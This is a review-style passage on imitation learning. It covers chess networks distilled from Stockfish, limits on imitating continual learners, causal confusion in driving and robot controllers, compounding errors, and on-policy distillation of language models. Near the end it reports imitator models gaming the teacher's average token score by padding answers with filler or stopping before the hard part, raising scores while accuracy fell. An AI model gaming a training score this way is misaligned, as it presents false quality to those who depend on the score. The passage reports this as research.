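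More accurate labels did not help either. Stockfish labeled moves more accurately when it searched for 500 milliseconds per move instead of 50, but a small network trained on those labels solved 83.3% of puzzles, compared with 84.0% for the shorter search. The network apparently could not use the extra accuracy.

Some of the gap has other causes. The transformers improved with every increase in size, on the training data as well as on new positions, so the largest one had probably not reached the limit of what a network without search can do. With the number of parameters held fixed, puzzle accuracy rose from 79.5% with 8 layers to 81.3% with 16, then fell to 79.5% with 32. If the number of successive steps were the only obstacle, the deepest network should have done best, although its layers were also narrower.

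The design of the network matters too. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, built a transformer of about 240 million parameters with a better way of representing how squares relate to one another. In their tests, it reached an Elo of 2385 without search and solved 97.6% of the puzzles, compared with 2299 and 93.5% for the older 270-million-parameter network. It also used less computation. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design, because they trained their network on games an engine had played against itself, not on Stockfish's evaluations. But it shows that the lack of search doesn't account for all of the 412 points.

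A network that disagrees with a search engine is sometimes right. Monroe and Chalmers describe a position in which one side could hold a draw with a fortress, a defensive set-up that the opponent can't break. Their network gave a probability of 76% to a draw and 93% to the only move that secured it. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still scored the game as if one side were seven pawns ahead, so a faithful copy of it would have been wrong too.

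### Unusual positions

The ChessBench positions come from ordinary games. To test a network on positions absent from its training data, Mészáros and colleagues removed all boards that can arise only after a pawn promotes, such as those with three white queens or with two bishops of one side on squares of the same colour. These boards made up less than half a percent of the data. The researchers then compared the network's moves with those of Stockfish 17.

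| Positions | Legal moves | Same top move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Test positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Test positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Artificial boards with up to 15 knights and 4 rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

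The network had learned the rules well enough to apply them to boards unlike any in its data. Its few illegal moves in the unusual puzzles all moved a pinned piece, exposing the network's own king. It did this in 4 of 342 positions with a pinned piece. Each time, the piece moved in a way its type allows, but the network failed to account for the opponent's possible reply.

Unfamiliar pieces barely affected puzzle results but nearly halved agreement with the comparison engine on the test positions. Unlike a puzzle, which has one clearly best move, an ordinary position may have several good ones, so many of the disagreements on test positions could be harmless. On the artificial boards, White is so far ahead that many moves must win. The comparison engine was also a newer version than the teacher and searched differently, so even the 56.3% agreement on ordinary positions is not a pure measure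 of how closely the network copied its teacher.

Whole games give a better idea of playing strength. In a tournament with five weakened versions of Stockfish, Mészáros and colleagues' network came third in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank. Against other programs, the rating of Ruoss and colleagues' 9-million-parameter network fell from 2054 in ordinary chess to 1539 in Chess960. But on Lichess, Mészáros and colleagues' network had almost the same rating in both games, 1550 and 1571. They suggest that its human opponents also rely on memorised openings and patterns, while Stockfish searches for the best move in either variant.

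### Copying a teacher that keeps learning

Stockfish's search ends when it chooses a move, and playing a game does not change its evaluation network. Other teachers change as they act. A person who studies a subject for a year gains new concepts and skills, and a program that learns by trial and error adjusts its weights. Steven Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) that an imitator whose weights no longer change cannot copy this kind of teacher.

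Byrnes gives the example of a deep Q network, a program that learns to play Atari games from the score alone. It starts with random moves in Breakout and improves over a million steps. A transformer is trained to predict the network's moves throughout, and then its weights are frozen and it plays on its own. Byrnes accepts that an imitator can reproduce a learner's skills at a given stage. He doesn't expect it to keep improving for another ten million moves and find strategies that its teacher had never shown it.

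The argument depends on which functions the imitator can learn. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable program, would eventually identify the deep Q network's own learning procedure and run it, so the imitator would keep improving. But no real computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. A transformer can only become the best match among the functions that transformers compute. Once its weights are frozen, only its activations, the temporary values it calculates from its input, can change. They would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight updates, each building on the last. According to Byrnes, the only practical way to find out where millions of learning steps lead is to carry them out, and a developer who does that is running the learning algorithm instead of imitating it.

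He makes an exception for short periods, since there is evidence that a transformer's activations can imitate a few steps of weight updates. He also thinks a language model can imitate a person who has just spent a month learning category theory, a branch of mathematics that its training data cover. But he doesn't think it can imitate the process of learning well enough to continue for years into a field that its data do not contain.

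Several readers of the essay replied that the limit comes from transformers, not from imitation. One noted that a transformer with D layers can perform at most about D successive learning steps in a single pass, however it is trained. A recurrent network, which carries an internal state from each step to the next, has no such limit. Byrnes agrees that a recurrent network with a billion numbers in its state could in principle store and update the weights of another learner, but he doubts that training would produce such a network or that it would run with an acceptable amount of compute.

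In a small example, another reader trained a recurrent network on 50-step runs to imitate a program that chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. The network went on learning successfully up to step 100, so a frozen imitator can copy a learning rule and use it for longer than it did in training. But this rule only has to track a count and an average payout for each machine, which is far less than the weights of a game-playing network.

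A language model can also write notes to itself and read them later, which gets around the limit on successive steps. Byrnes answers with a thought experiment in which a model whose training data contain no linear algebra is given textbooks on the subject and unlimited space for notes. He predicts that it would fail to extend the subject, because it would have to make sense of the textbooks and its own notes from scratch each time it produced a word. His opponent thinks a model could learn to write explanations that suit its own way of processing text, so that each new concept becomes easy to use once written down. Neither had an experiment to settle the matter.

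In related experiments, researchers have trained a transformer on the full learning history of another program. One reader cited *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, where the imitator reached high scores in fewer attempts than its teacher. Byrnes points out that the imitator had probably also trained on the teacher's later, better play. Someone who watches a friend spend an hour working out how to beat a video game opponent may then win in five minutes, without having learned how to work out such things. To test whether an imitator has learned how to improve or has only copied its teacher's better play, he proposes cutting off the training data well before the teacher stops improving, then checking whether the frozen imitator goes on to outperform anything in that data. The reader accepted his objection to this result but was less sure that it applied to others, in which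 the imitator had handled tasks unlike those it trained on.

Defenders of imitation reply more generally that humans learn, so a good enough imitation of a human should learn too. They say today's imitators fall short because they imitate people accurately only over short periods, and that better methods could extend that period, perhaps by letting the imitator's weights change while it is in use. The two sides have compared their views on a chess example, in which AlphaZero plays against itself until it reaches an Elo of 2500 and an imitator trains on every stage of its progress. Byrnes is confident that a frozen transformer could not continue the process to 3500. A defender of imitation agreed about present methods but thought that a future imitator could do it if it had a simulated board and could play about as many games as AlphaZero would have needed.

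Much of the remaining disagreement is about what should count as imitation. An imitator that changes through millions of practice games needs a rule for deciding which changes to keep. The teacher's record can't supply that rule directly, because it stops at 2500. Either the imitator has inferred from the record how its teacher learns, which nobody has shown at this scale, or its developers have given it a second objective, such as winning. If they have added an objective, the argument that imitation is safe because the system only does what a human would do no longer applies to everything the system has learned.

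## Controllers that learn the wrong cause of an action

The chess networks drew games they should have won partly because they could not see the earlier moves. But giving an imitator more information can also make it perform worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two identical networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other sees the same image with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well, but on the road only the network with the masked dashboard drives well, because the other has learned to brake when the brake light is on.

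This is causal confusion: the imitator bases its actions on something that accompanies the teacher's action but doesn't cause it.

### Why the recordings reward the wrong rule

Suppose a driver either brakes or accelerates in each of a recording's 1,000 frames and changes action 20 times. The brake light shows the last action, and a network that simply repeats it makes 20 mistakes, so it is right on 98% of the frames. A network that based its choice on the road instead of the light and was right 97% of the time would make 30 mistakes, so it would look like the worse imitator.

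The rule's 20 mistakes occur in the frames where the driver reacted to something. They do little harm in a held-out test because, at the next frame, the rule gets the driver's true last action from the recording, so the mistake does not carry over. When the rule drives the car, it repeats its own last action, so a car that starts with the brake on never moves.

Suppose the driver in the same example brakes in 300 of the 1,000 frames, in ten separate stretches, and the light shows whether the brake was on in the previous frame. The driver is braking in 290 of the 300 frames with the light on, so the probability of braking is about 97% when the light is on. It is about 1.4% when the light is off. If an experimenter instead switched the light on and off at random, the driver would ignore it and brake in about 30% of frames either way.

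In causal theory, p(A | X) is the probability of action A given that X has been observed, and p(A | do(X)) is its probability when someone has set X from outside. Recordings determine only the first, but the imitator needs the second, because once it is driving, its own actions switch the light. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a learner can get all probabilities of the second kind right only if it has identified which inputs cause the teacher's actions.

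### Adding the previous action to the input

To test this, the researchers used five simulated tasks: MountainCar, in which a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill; Hopper, which simulates a one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, they trained two networks with the same architecture on the same demonstrations. One received the teacher's previous action along with its usual input, either as an extra number or as a digit drawn on the game screen. The other received random noise in place of the number, or the unaltered screen.

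According to the paper's appendix, the researchers trained a program as the expert for each task by reinforcement learning, then recorded its behavior as the demonstrations. They added the extra input themselves, so they knew it did not cause the expert's actions. However, the results don't show how strong the effect would be with human demonstrators, whose actions may be either more or less repetitive.

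All the networks had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations grew, the networks that didn't see the previous action earned rewards that approached the expert's, while those that saw it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the network that saw the previous action had the lower loss on held-out demonstrations but still earned less reward. Ordinary overfitting can't explain this, since it would have raised the held-out loss.

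A standard statistical test also could not find the false cause in the recordings. In MountainCar, the expert uses two inputs, and the researchers added a third that it does not use. The expert's two inputs shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with its action, and the third shared 0.654. Once the previous state and action were known, those figures fell to 0.013 and 0.019 for the expert's inputs and 0.027 for the false cause. Under the usual test, none of the three would count as a cause. The test fails because the car's previous state and action exactly determine its present position, so the position adds no new information even though the expert acts on it.

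### Driving with a record of the past

An imitator can infer the previous action from its inputs even if nobody deliberately includes it. In *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) trained networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V by copying the game's navigation system. The networks' inputs were a view of the road ahead and an overhead view of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. In some versions, the overhead view also showed the path the car had just taken. De Haan and colleagues reproduce the first two rows of this table, and the other two come from the original paper.

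| Overhead view | Recent path shown | Held-out loss ("perplexity") | Distance between interventions | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with the car | No | 0.989 | 268.95 | 3.38 |
| Turns with the car | Yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 6.49 |
| North always up | No | 0.969 | 235.85 | 2.46 |
| North always up | Yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 6.60 |

Networks given the recent path predicted the teacher's actions better but drove worse. Collision rates varied widely between runs, so the exact ratios mean little, but the pattern was the same in both views. In the view that turns with the car, adding a road map shortened the distance to 218.94. Unlike the recent path, it also made the held-out loss slightly worse, so a developer would have had some warning.

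Wang and colleagues blamed overfitting to the teacher's data, while de Haan and colleagues call the result strong evidence of causal confusion. We can't tell from the table which explanation is right, because the path contains useful information as well as traces of past actions. The table does show that a few examples of recovery are not enough to prevent the problem, since Wang and colleagues had disturbed the teacher's controls every 30 seconds to include some in the data.

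#### The inertia problem

A car's speed can mislead an imitator in the same way. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, trained networks in the driving simulator CARLA. A car waiting at a red light is stationary in one frame and almost always stationary in the next, so a network can learn that a stopped car should stay stopped. The car then stops too often and has trouble starting again. The researchers call this the inertia problem. They could not simply remove speed from the input, because the network needs it to tell when to accelerate or brake.

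The researchers trained networks on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving. With more training data, a larger share of test drives failed because the car sat still, and most of the best results came from only 10 hours. All the data came from one town, and most driving consists of a few simple behaviours, so the extra hours added many ordinary frames but little variety.

As a partial remedy, the researchers also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the camera image, so that it would rely less on the speed reading. In an unfamiliar town with new weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, though some cars still got stuck. Two networks that differed only in their random seed also failed in different ways: one tended to stop for no reason, and the other tended to hit other vehicles.

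#### The copycat problem

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) studied imitators that see several recent observations. The researchers expected such an imitator to repeat its last action if the teacher's actions were strongly correlated over time and the imitator could work out the last action from the observations. Two successive camera frames may be enough to work it out.

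Their test needs no access to the imitator's internals. They trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it, first on the teacher's behaviour and then on the imitator's. If the imitator is a copycat, its actions should be easier to predict than the teacher's, and they were in all six simulated robot tasks. On Hopper, the squared error was 0.0086 for the teacher and 0.0011 for the imitator. Imitators that were more predictable relative to their teachers also tended to earn less reward. One walking robot kept its right knee straight when it should have bent it, and fell over. Some imitators of a running robot never started to move.

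Wen and colleagues' remedy trains a second network to recover the previous action from the imitator's internal features, and trains the imitator to prevent this. Because the previous action does help predict the next one, removing every trace of it would discard useful information. They therefore also give the second network the correct next action, so that training doesn't push the imitator to discard information that the two actions share. The method works from recordings alone, but developers must know in advance which false cause to remove.

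### Asking the teacher where the candidates disagree

De Haan and colleagues' own remedy can be used even when the developers don't know the false cause. Each of an imitator's n inputs may or may not be a cause of the teacher's action, so there are 2ⁿ possible causal graphs. Training a separate policy for each graph would be impractical, so the researchers train one network to act as all of them. For each training example, they pick a graph at random, set the inputs it excludes to zero, and give the network the graph as an extra input. This produces a family of policies trained on the same recordings but relying on different inputs.

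To choose among these policies, the researchers run a mixture of them and collect the situations it reaches. They measure disagreement in each situation as the average KL divergence between the candidates' action probabilities and the mixture's, then ask the teacher what to do where disagreement is highest. In the driving example, this might be an empty road with the brake light on, where the candidate that relies on the light would brake and the one that relies on the road would accelerate. The teacher's answer would count against one of them. In an ordinary frame, with a pedestrian ahead and the light on, both would brake, so the teacher's answer would not help choose between them.

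Thirty inputs give about a billion possible graphs, too many to score one by one, so the method scores a sample of them by how well their policies match the teacher's answers. It then fits a weight for each input from those scores and returns the most probable graph under those weights.

DAgger has the teacher label situations that the imitator reaches, then retrains the imitator on them. On MountainCar and Hopper, the imitator earned more reward with targeted queries than with DAgger, and it needed far fewer queries. DAgger needed hundreds of queries to reach similar rewards on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. The difference is plausible because targeted queries only have to select one of the policies the network has already learned. They would help less if the imitator lacked a skill, such as recovering from a skid, that it could not gain from any choice of inputs.

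The queries closed only part of the gap to the networks that had never seen the previous action, and they did not work on the Atari games. The researchers suspect that agreeing with the expert is an imperfect proxy for earning reward. As an alternative, they ran candidate policies and compared the total reward of each run. This recovered most of the lost reward on MountainCar and Hopper within tens of runs, and it also helped on all three Atari games. In Pong, the graph chosen by this method kept the ball and paddles and discarded the digit. But the method requires a reward, and developers often use imitation to avoid having to specify one.

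Both versions work best when each input stands for one feature of the situation. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's three inputs using a fixed rotation, the score after 20 queries fell from −140 to −165. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, argue that separate features are not strictly necessary. They applied the method to ordinary image features in a simulated two-armed robot that had learned to pass a cube from one arm to the other with six irrelevant cubes in view. When they removed those cubes, the standard policy's performance dropped sharply, while the version that selected its inputs did much better. This case is simpler than the brake light because the robot's own actions had not produced the misleading cue.

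A teacher's gaze can also reveal the causes of their actions. In *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, Saran, Zhang and colleagues (2020) penalised networks for ignoring parts of the screen that people look at during play. This improved behavioural cloning by 95% on average over 20 Atari games, and they attribute part of the gain to less causal confusion.

### Is the problem causal?

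In *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021), Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues argue that these failures are a form of distribution shift and that causal language misdescribes them. In their view, nothing in de Haan and colleagues' experiments was hidden from the imitator, so there was no true confounder.

In the driving example, the figures of 97% and 30% differ because they are calculated from the light alone, but the network can also see the road. The recording has ten frames in which the light is on and the driver accelerates because the road has cleared, and ten in which the light is off and the driver brakes. To fit those twenty frames too, the network has to use the road. If the imitator sees every cause, can represent the teacher's policy, and has unlimited data covering every combination of inputs, behavioural cloning will find the right policy. On this view, the imitator fails because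 it has too few informative frames or is the wrong kind of model. Feedback then makes a small error serious, because one mistaken press of the brake turns on the light, which leads the imitator to brake again.

Spencer and colleagues also report that plain cloning gave reasonable results when they repeated earlier experiments with better optimisation and different networks. With 25 demonstrations, it scored −107.8 on MountainCar, against the teacher's −99.6, and 3,258 on Hopper, against the teacher's 3,554. These experiments used the standard benchmarks, so they did not directly test what happens when the input includes the previous action.

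Other evidence from de Haan and colleagues fits this account. Some of their networks caught up when given more demonstrations. Adding the previous action as an input also made no significant difference to GAIL, a method that trains the imitator by letting it act and comparing its behaviour with the teacher's. The imitator's experience of its own mistakes was therefore enough, without a causal graph. But GAIL needed about 1,500 runs on Hopper to match what selecting the inputs achieved in tens of runs. Codevilla and colleagues' finding that more data made inertia worse doesn't contradict this account, because the extra hours added few new situations.

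Spencer and colleagues accept that a hidden confounder would be different, because the imitator would fail even with unlimited data. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) builds such cases. In one, a four-legged robot crosses a maze where wind disturbs its compass. Imitators that use the compass turn into walls when the wind changes direction. Those that ignore it navigate by position, joint angles and velocities, and learn to get through.

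When everything is visible to the imitator, the causal and distribution-shift explanations mostly agree about when it will fail, and they differ mainly in the remedy they suggest. The causal explanation suggests finding out which inputs to ignore, while the distribution-shift explanation suggests training for the situations the imitator will reach. Spencer and colleagues propose doing the latter in a simulator, by giving more weight to demonstrations that resemble those situations. This doesn't require asking the teacher anything more, but it works only if the teacher sometimes visited such situations.

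### Robots with memory

Robots often need memory, for instance to recall which drawers they have already searched, so developers can't avoid the problem by limiting them to current observations. *Workspace Models* (2026) still lists causal confusion and copycat behaviour among the risks of giving a robot its full history.

Newer policies can also make the opposite error and depend too little on their past actions. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, repeated the predictability test on three simulated tasks. Older policies, which output a single best estimate of the action, were more predictable from their past actions than the teacher was. Diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, depended on past actions 10 to 100 times less strongly than the teacher did. Training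 these policies to reconstruct their past actions, the information that Wen and colleagues tried to limit, brought the dependence close to the teacher's and raised success rates about threefold on average.

The best recent evidence on the cause comes from *BPP* (Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026). In one task, a robot had to enter a seven-digit password on buttons that changed places between attempts, so it had to keep track of how many it had pressed. The researchers also trained the network to report that number, which improved its accuracy on the teacher's recordings. But when the robot acted for itself, the network's accuracy was 18%, compared with 86% without the extra training, and the robot's success rate was 19%, compared with 56%. The network had learned to infer the count from cues that were reliable only in the teacher's recordings.

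Mark and colleagues conclude that the recordings cover too few of the possible histories, which supports Spencer and colleagues' diagnosis. Training the policy to predict 50 future actions instead of 10 reduced the problem, presumably because repeating the last action is a poor way to predict an action 50 steps ahead. Their main remedy is to have a vision-language model pick out a few key moments, such as each button press, and to give the policy those instead of the full history. Different histories then produce similar inputs, so the recordings cover more of the inputs the policy will receive. On real robots, this raised success rates by 70% over the best alternative. In practice, the method resembles a causal remedy, because someone still has to decide which past events matter.

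Withholding a misleading input may not help if another input carries the same information. *Aero-VPA* (2026) describes a drone controller that copied its last velocity command. When its developers withheld the command, the controller relied on the measured velocity instead. Robot arms may have a similar weakness. *A Causality-aware Infer-diagnose-refine Framework for Test-time Modality Adaptation in VLA Models* (2026) cites work suggesting that a policy can underuse camera images because the robot's joint readings are an easier cue.

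Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, call the whole family of failures a "standing hazard" under either name. They kept a large robot model fixed because retraining such a model everywhere it is used is impractical. Instead, they trained a small network to add corrections to the model's actions, using moments when a human operator took over. The training target was the operator's action minus the model's action. If the model moves a joint to 5 and the operator moves it to 3, the target is −2.

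If the small network is shown the model's action, it can subtract that action exactly, which leaves it to predict the operator's whole action from the images. Guo and colleagues prove that, with this input, learning the correction is mathematically equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch, for any amount of data. A clone of the operator would do well with unlimited data, but the equivalence is harmful here because the small network has only a handful of takeovers to learn from.

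In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the original model succeeded 57.5% of the time. Corrections from a network that took the model's action as input reduced this to 40%, and in many of the failures the gripper hovered over the target, moving slightly back and forth until time ran out. When the researchers gave the network only the size of the model's intended step, success rose to 95%.

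## Language models and agents that must continue from their own errors

An imitator's own actions can put it in situations it handles badly, even when it has learned the right causes of the teacher's behaviour. A language model that writes a wrong number in the third line of a calculation has to write the fourth line using that number, and a coding agent that breaks a file has to keep working with the broken file. The teacher rarely made these mistakes, so the recordings of its behaviour contain few examples of what to do after them.

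### How one error becomes many

Suppose an imitator makes 100 decisions in a row, with a 1% chance of error at each step while it remains in situations the teacher showed it. If it always recovers by the next step, it is wrong on 100 × 0.01 = 1 step on average. If it never recovers, every step after its first error is wrong too. It is then right at step t only if it has made no error so far, which has a probability of 0.99ᵗ. The expected number of wrong steps is

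(1 − 0.99) + (1 − 0.99²) + … + (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 37

Over 10 steps, the same imitator would average about half a wrong step. Making the task ten times longer multiplies the number of wrong steps by about 70, because a longer task has more chances for a first error and more steps that can go wrong after it. An imitator that needs five steps to get back on course would average about five wrong steps over 100 steps.

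In 2010, Ross and Bagnell turned this reasoning into a theorem. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) restates it. Let H be the number of steps, each worth up to one point, and let ε be the imitator's average error rate in the teacher's situations. The imitator can fall short of the teacher's total score by an amount proportional to εH². Ross and Bagnell also found a three-state environment where the shortfall is that large.

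DAgger, which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, has the teacher label the situations the imitator reaches, then retrains the imitator on those labels. After several rounds, the training data include the imitator's typical mistakes and how the teacher would recover from them.

The bound on the shortfall is proportional to μεH, where H is the length of the task, ε is the error rate in situations the imitator visits, and μ is the most that one wrong action can add to the shortfall if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If a car drifts out of its lane but can steer back, μ is small and the bound grows only linearly with H. But μ can be as large as H if one wrong step sends a robot off a cliff, and the bound is then quadratic again.

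### When asking the teacher cannot help

Foster and colleagues show that learning from recordings alone is not always much harder on long tasks, although researchers had interpreted these bounds that way for more than a decade. They assume that the imitator can represent the teacher's policy exactly and that it uses the same parameters at every step, as a language model does. They also assume that training minimises the log loss, −ln π(a | s), over all the recorded runs.

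If the teacher always takes the same action in the same situation, the imitator's shortfall is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

8R ln(2N/δ) / n

where R is the highest possible total reward, N is the number of policies the imitator could learn, and n is the number of recorded runs. The number of steps does not appear. If every step earns up to a point, R equals H and the shortfall grows linearly, as with DAgger. If only the final answer counts, R is 1 and length makes no difference.

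The choice of loss matters because the classical analysis uses the average number of wrong actions per step and must then assume that each one has the worst possible consequences, whereas the log loss applies to whole runs. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the log losses add up to the negative logarithm of the probability that the imitator would have taken all the teacher's actions. Minimising this sum is maximum-likelihood estimation, and the standard bounds on its error depend on the number of runs, not on their length.

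The proof also uses the fact that the imitator and the teacher take the same actions, and so pass through the same situations, until they first disagree. The chance that they disagree somewhere in a run is therefore the same whichever of them is acting, and the teacher's recordings are enough to bound it. The imitator loses at most R if they disagree and nothing if they don't.

The theorem is consistent with the figure of 37 wrong steps, which assumed a fixed error rate of 1% per step and therefore a 63% chance of at least one error in 100 steps. The theorem limits the chance of a disagreement anywhere in the run, and this limit does not change with the run's length. To meet it on longer tasks, an imitator must have a lower chance of making its first error at each step, which is possible because longer recordings contain more examples.

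Under these assumptions, asking the teacher online gives no general advantage. Foster and colleagues construct a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, in which a wrong action loses at most one point. Every learning method, even one that queries the teacher at each step, has a shortfall of at least a constant times H/n. Teachers that act at random are harder to learn from. When every step earns points, the number of runs needed can grow with H², even if the learner queries the teacher.

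In experiments, the researchers gave the imitator the same architecture as the teacher. They varied the length of a simulated walking task from 50 to 500 steps and the length of the Atari game BeamRider from 50 to 300. They also adjusted the rewards so that longer runs were not worth more. The imitator's shortfall did not grow with length in either task. It did grow in a task of closing brackets in the right order, which the researchers attribute to longer sequences requiring a more complex policy. Squared error did about as well as log loss on the walking task, so the choice of loss mattered less than in the theory.

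The assumptions are hard to meet. Stanton and colleagues' image networks could represent their teachers exactly, but training did not produce the matching weights. A small language model often can't represent a large one. Foster and colleagues also describe cases where asking the teacher helps. In one, the teacher's first action is very hard to predict, but any mistake is easy to repair at the second step. An imitator trained only on recordings has to learn the difficult first action, while one trained with DAgger can learn the repair.

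### Teachers that make random slips

Language models often learn more when a teacher evaluates text the models wrote than when they copy the teacher's finished answers. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that does not require the imitator to be smaller than the teacher. It assumes the learner is meant to match a clean expert but can observe only a noisy one. At each step, the noisy expert follows the clean expert's policy with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws its action from some other distribution.

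Recordings of such a teacher can be nearly useless on long tasks. If the teacher slips at a rate of η per step, the chance that a run of H steps contains no slip is (1 − η)ᴴ. For a 5% slip rate and 100 steps, that is about one run in 170. In the worst case, a run that has gone off course provides no information about what the clean expert would have done later. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of recordings needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the learner knows exactly how the noise works.

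The imitator can avoid this by acting for itself and asking the noisy teacher what to do in each situation it reaches. A mistake by the teacher then makes one label wrong but does not affect the rest of the run. The number of runs needed grows at most with the square of the run's length, and in some cases does not depend on length.

The researchers tested this on a small transformer that had to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out each intermediate result. When the teacher made no errors, cloning its recorded answers was the fastest way to learn. They then gave the teacher a 20% chance of error at each token and made all its output after the first error random. Cloning learned nothing, and neither did two standard methods that use the imitator's own text, even after more than a million queries. Only the researchers' variant reached perfect accuracy. The main difference is that in their variant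 the imitator always writes its most probable token during training, while the standard methods sample from its probabilities and so add random errors to the text the teacher evaluates.

They also tested mathematical word problems, with a teacher of 1 billion parameters and an imitator of 270 million. Every method that used the imitator's own text did much better than cloning, even with the teacher at its normal setting. One condition for Foster and colleagues' result is that the imitator can represent the teacher's policy, and this imitator was probably too small to do so.

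The two theories also measure success differently. Foster and colleagues compare the imitator with the teacher that made the recordings, while Sriraman and colleagues compare it with a clean expert that it never observes. An imitator that matches the clean expert leaves out the teacher's slips, so it performs better than the teacher but copies the teacher less faithfully.

### On-policy distillation

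In language models, the usual way to train on the imitator's own text is on-policy distillation. In Zhang (2026), in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, it appears as a descendant of DAgger, and the survey notes its use in public reports on the models Qwen3, MiMo, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4. A common version works as follows:

1. The imitator receives a prompt and writes a complete answer, sampling each token from its own probabilities.
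2. The teacher processes the same prompt and answer. At each position, it computes the probability it would have given to the imitator's token after the text so far, including any mistakes.
3. The token's score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the imitator's. If the imitator gave a token a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the score is ln 2, or about +0.7. If the imitator gave a wrong number 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the score is about −3.9.
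4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. The imitator then writes new answers, and the process repeats.

The score, averaged over the imitator's choices at one position, is the negative of the KL divergence from imitator to teacher, so training reduces this divergence, called reverse KL, in the situations the imitator reaches. In DAgger the teacher supplies its own action, but here it only scores the imitator's. Zhang points out that a negative score makes a token less likely without indicating what should replace it. Some versions address this by comparing the two models' probabilities for many possible tokens at each position.

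### When the teacher's scores mislead

The method relies on the teacher's probabilities remaining useful after text the teacher would not have written. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter imitator and a 32-billion-parameter teacher on competition mathematics. The imitator began each answer, and the teacher took over after a certain number of tokens. As the imitator's part grew longer, the teacher reached the right answer less often and gave a lower probability to its top choice. The teacher remained more confident when continuing its own text.

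Some of the drop in accuracy is expected because a longer passage by the weaker model has had more chances to go wrong. The drop in confidence affects training more directly, because when the teacher spreads its probability almost evenly over many tokens, its scores barely distinguish good continuations from bad ones. When Liu and colleagues varied the maximum answer length in training, results improved as the limit rose from 3,000 to 9,000 tokens, levelled off at around 16,000 and were worse at 39,000. They partly offset this by also rewarding tokens that left the teacher more confident at the next position, which raised a 7-billion-parameter imitator's average score on six mathematics and coding tests by 2.57 percentage points.

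A stronger teacher can also give worse guidance. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* describes an experiment with four teachers and one imitator, a 1.7-billion-parameter model without instruction training. The teacher that performed best itself produced the worst imitator, whose accuracy on a 2025 mathematics competition stayed near 2%. This teacher's average token scores were higher on the imitator's wrong answers than on its right ones, so training pushed the imitator towards wrong answers. A smaller teacher produced the best imitator. Its scores were also higher on wrong answers at first, but later became higher on right ones.

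In the same work, imitators could raise their average scores by changing the length of their answers. For example, if the 300 tokens of a wrong answer have scores that add up to −60, the average is −0.2. Adding 2,700 tokens of filler with a score of zero raises the average to −0.02, although the answer is still wrong. Some imitators padded their answers until they reached the length limit. Others wrote a standard opening that the teacher rated highly and then stopped before the difficult part. In both cases the average score rose while accuracy fell. Limiting extreme token scores prevented this.

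Even successful training may change the imitator less than it seems. On-policy distillation improved results when each model had only a few attempts at a problem, but with up to 1,024 attempts, the model without this training did nearly as well. The training had mostly made the imitator more likely to produce solutions it could already find occasionally.

### Agreement inside wrong answers

In *Outcome-Confounded Local Supervision in On-Policy Distillation*, Ma (2026) tested whether agreement with the teacher is a sign that the imitator is on the right track. An 8-billion-parameter imitator wrote 1,024 answers to mathematical problems, and a 32-billion-parameter teacher scored every token. The two models counted as agreeing on a token if the teacher's probability for it was between about 0.55 and 1.65 times the imitator's.

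| Share of all tokens | In right answers | In wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Models agree | 24.58% | 67.84% |
| Models disagree | 1.61% | 5.96% |

For about 68% of the tokens, the two models agreed but the answer containing the token turned out to be wrong. A second pair of models gave almost the same figure, 67.68%.

The number is less alarming than it sounds, because it mostly follows from two facts. The models agreed on 92% of all tokens. Wrong answers contained 74% of all tokens, because the imitator was usually wrong and its wrong answers were longer. If agreement had nothing to do with correctness, we would expect 0.92 × 0.74, or 68%, of tokens to be in wrong answers and have the models agree on them. It is more informative that agreement depended little on whether the answer was right. The models disagreed on 8% of the tokens in wrong answers and 6% of those in right ones.

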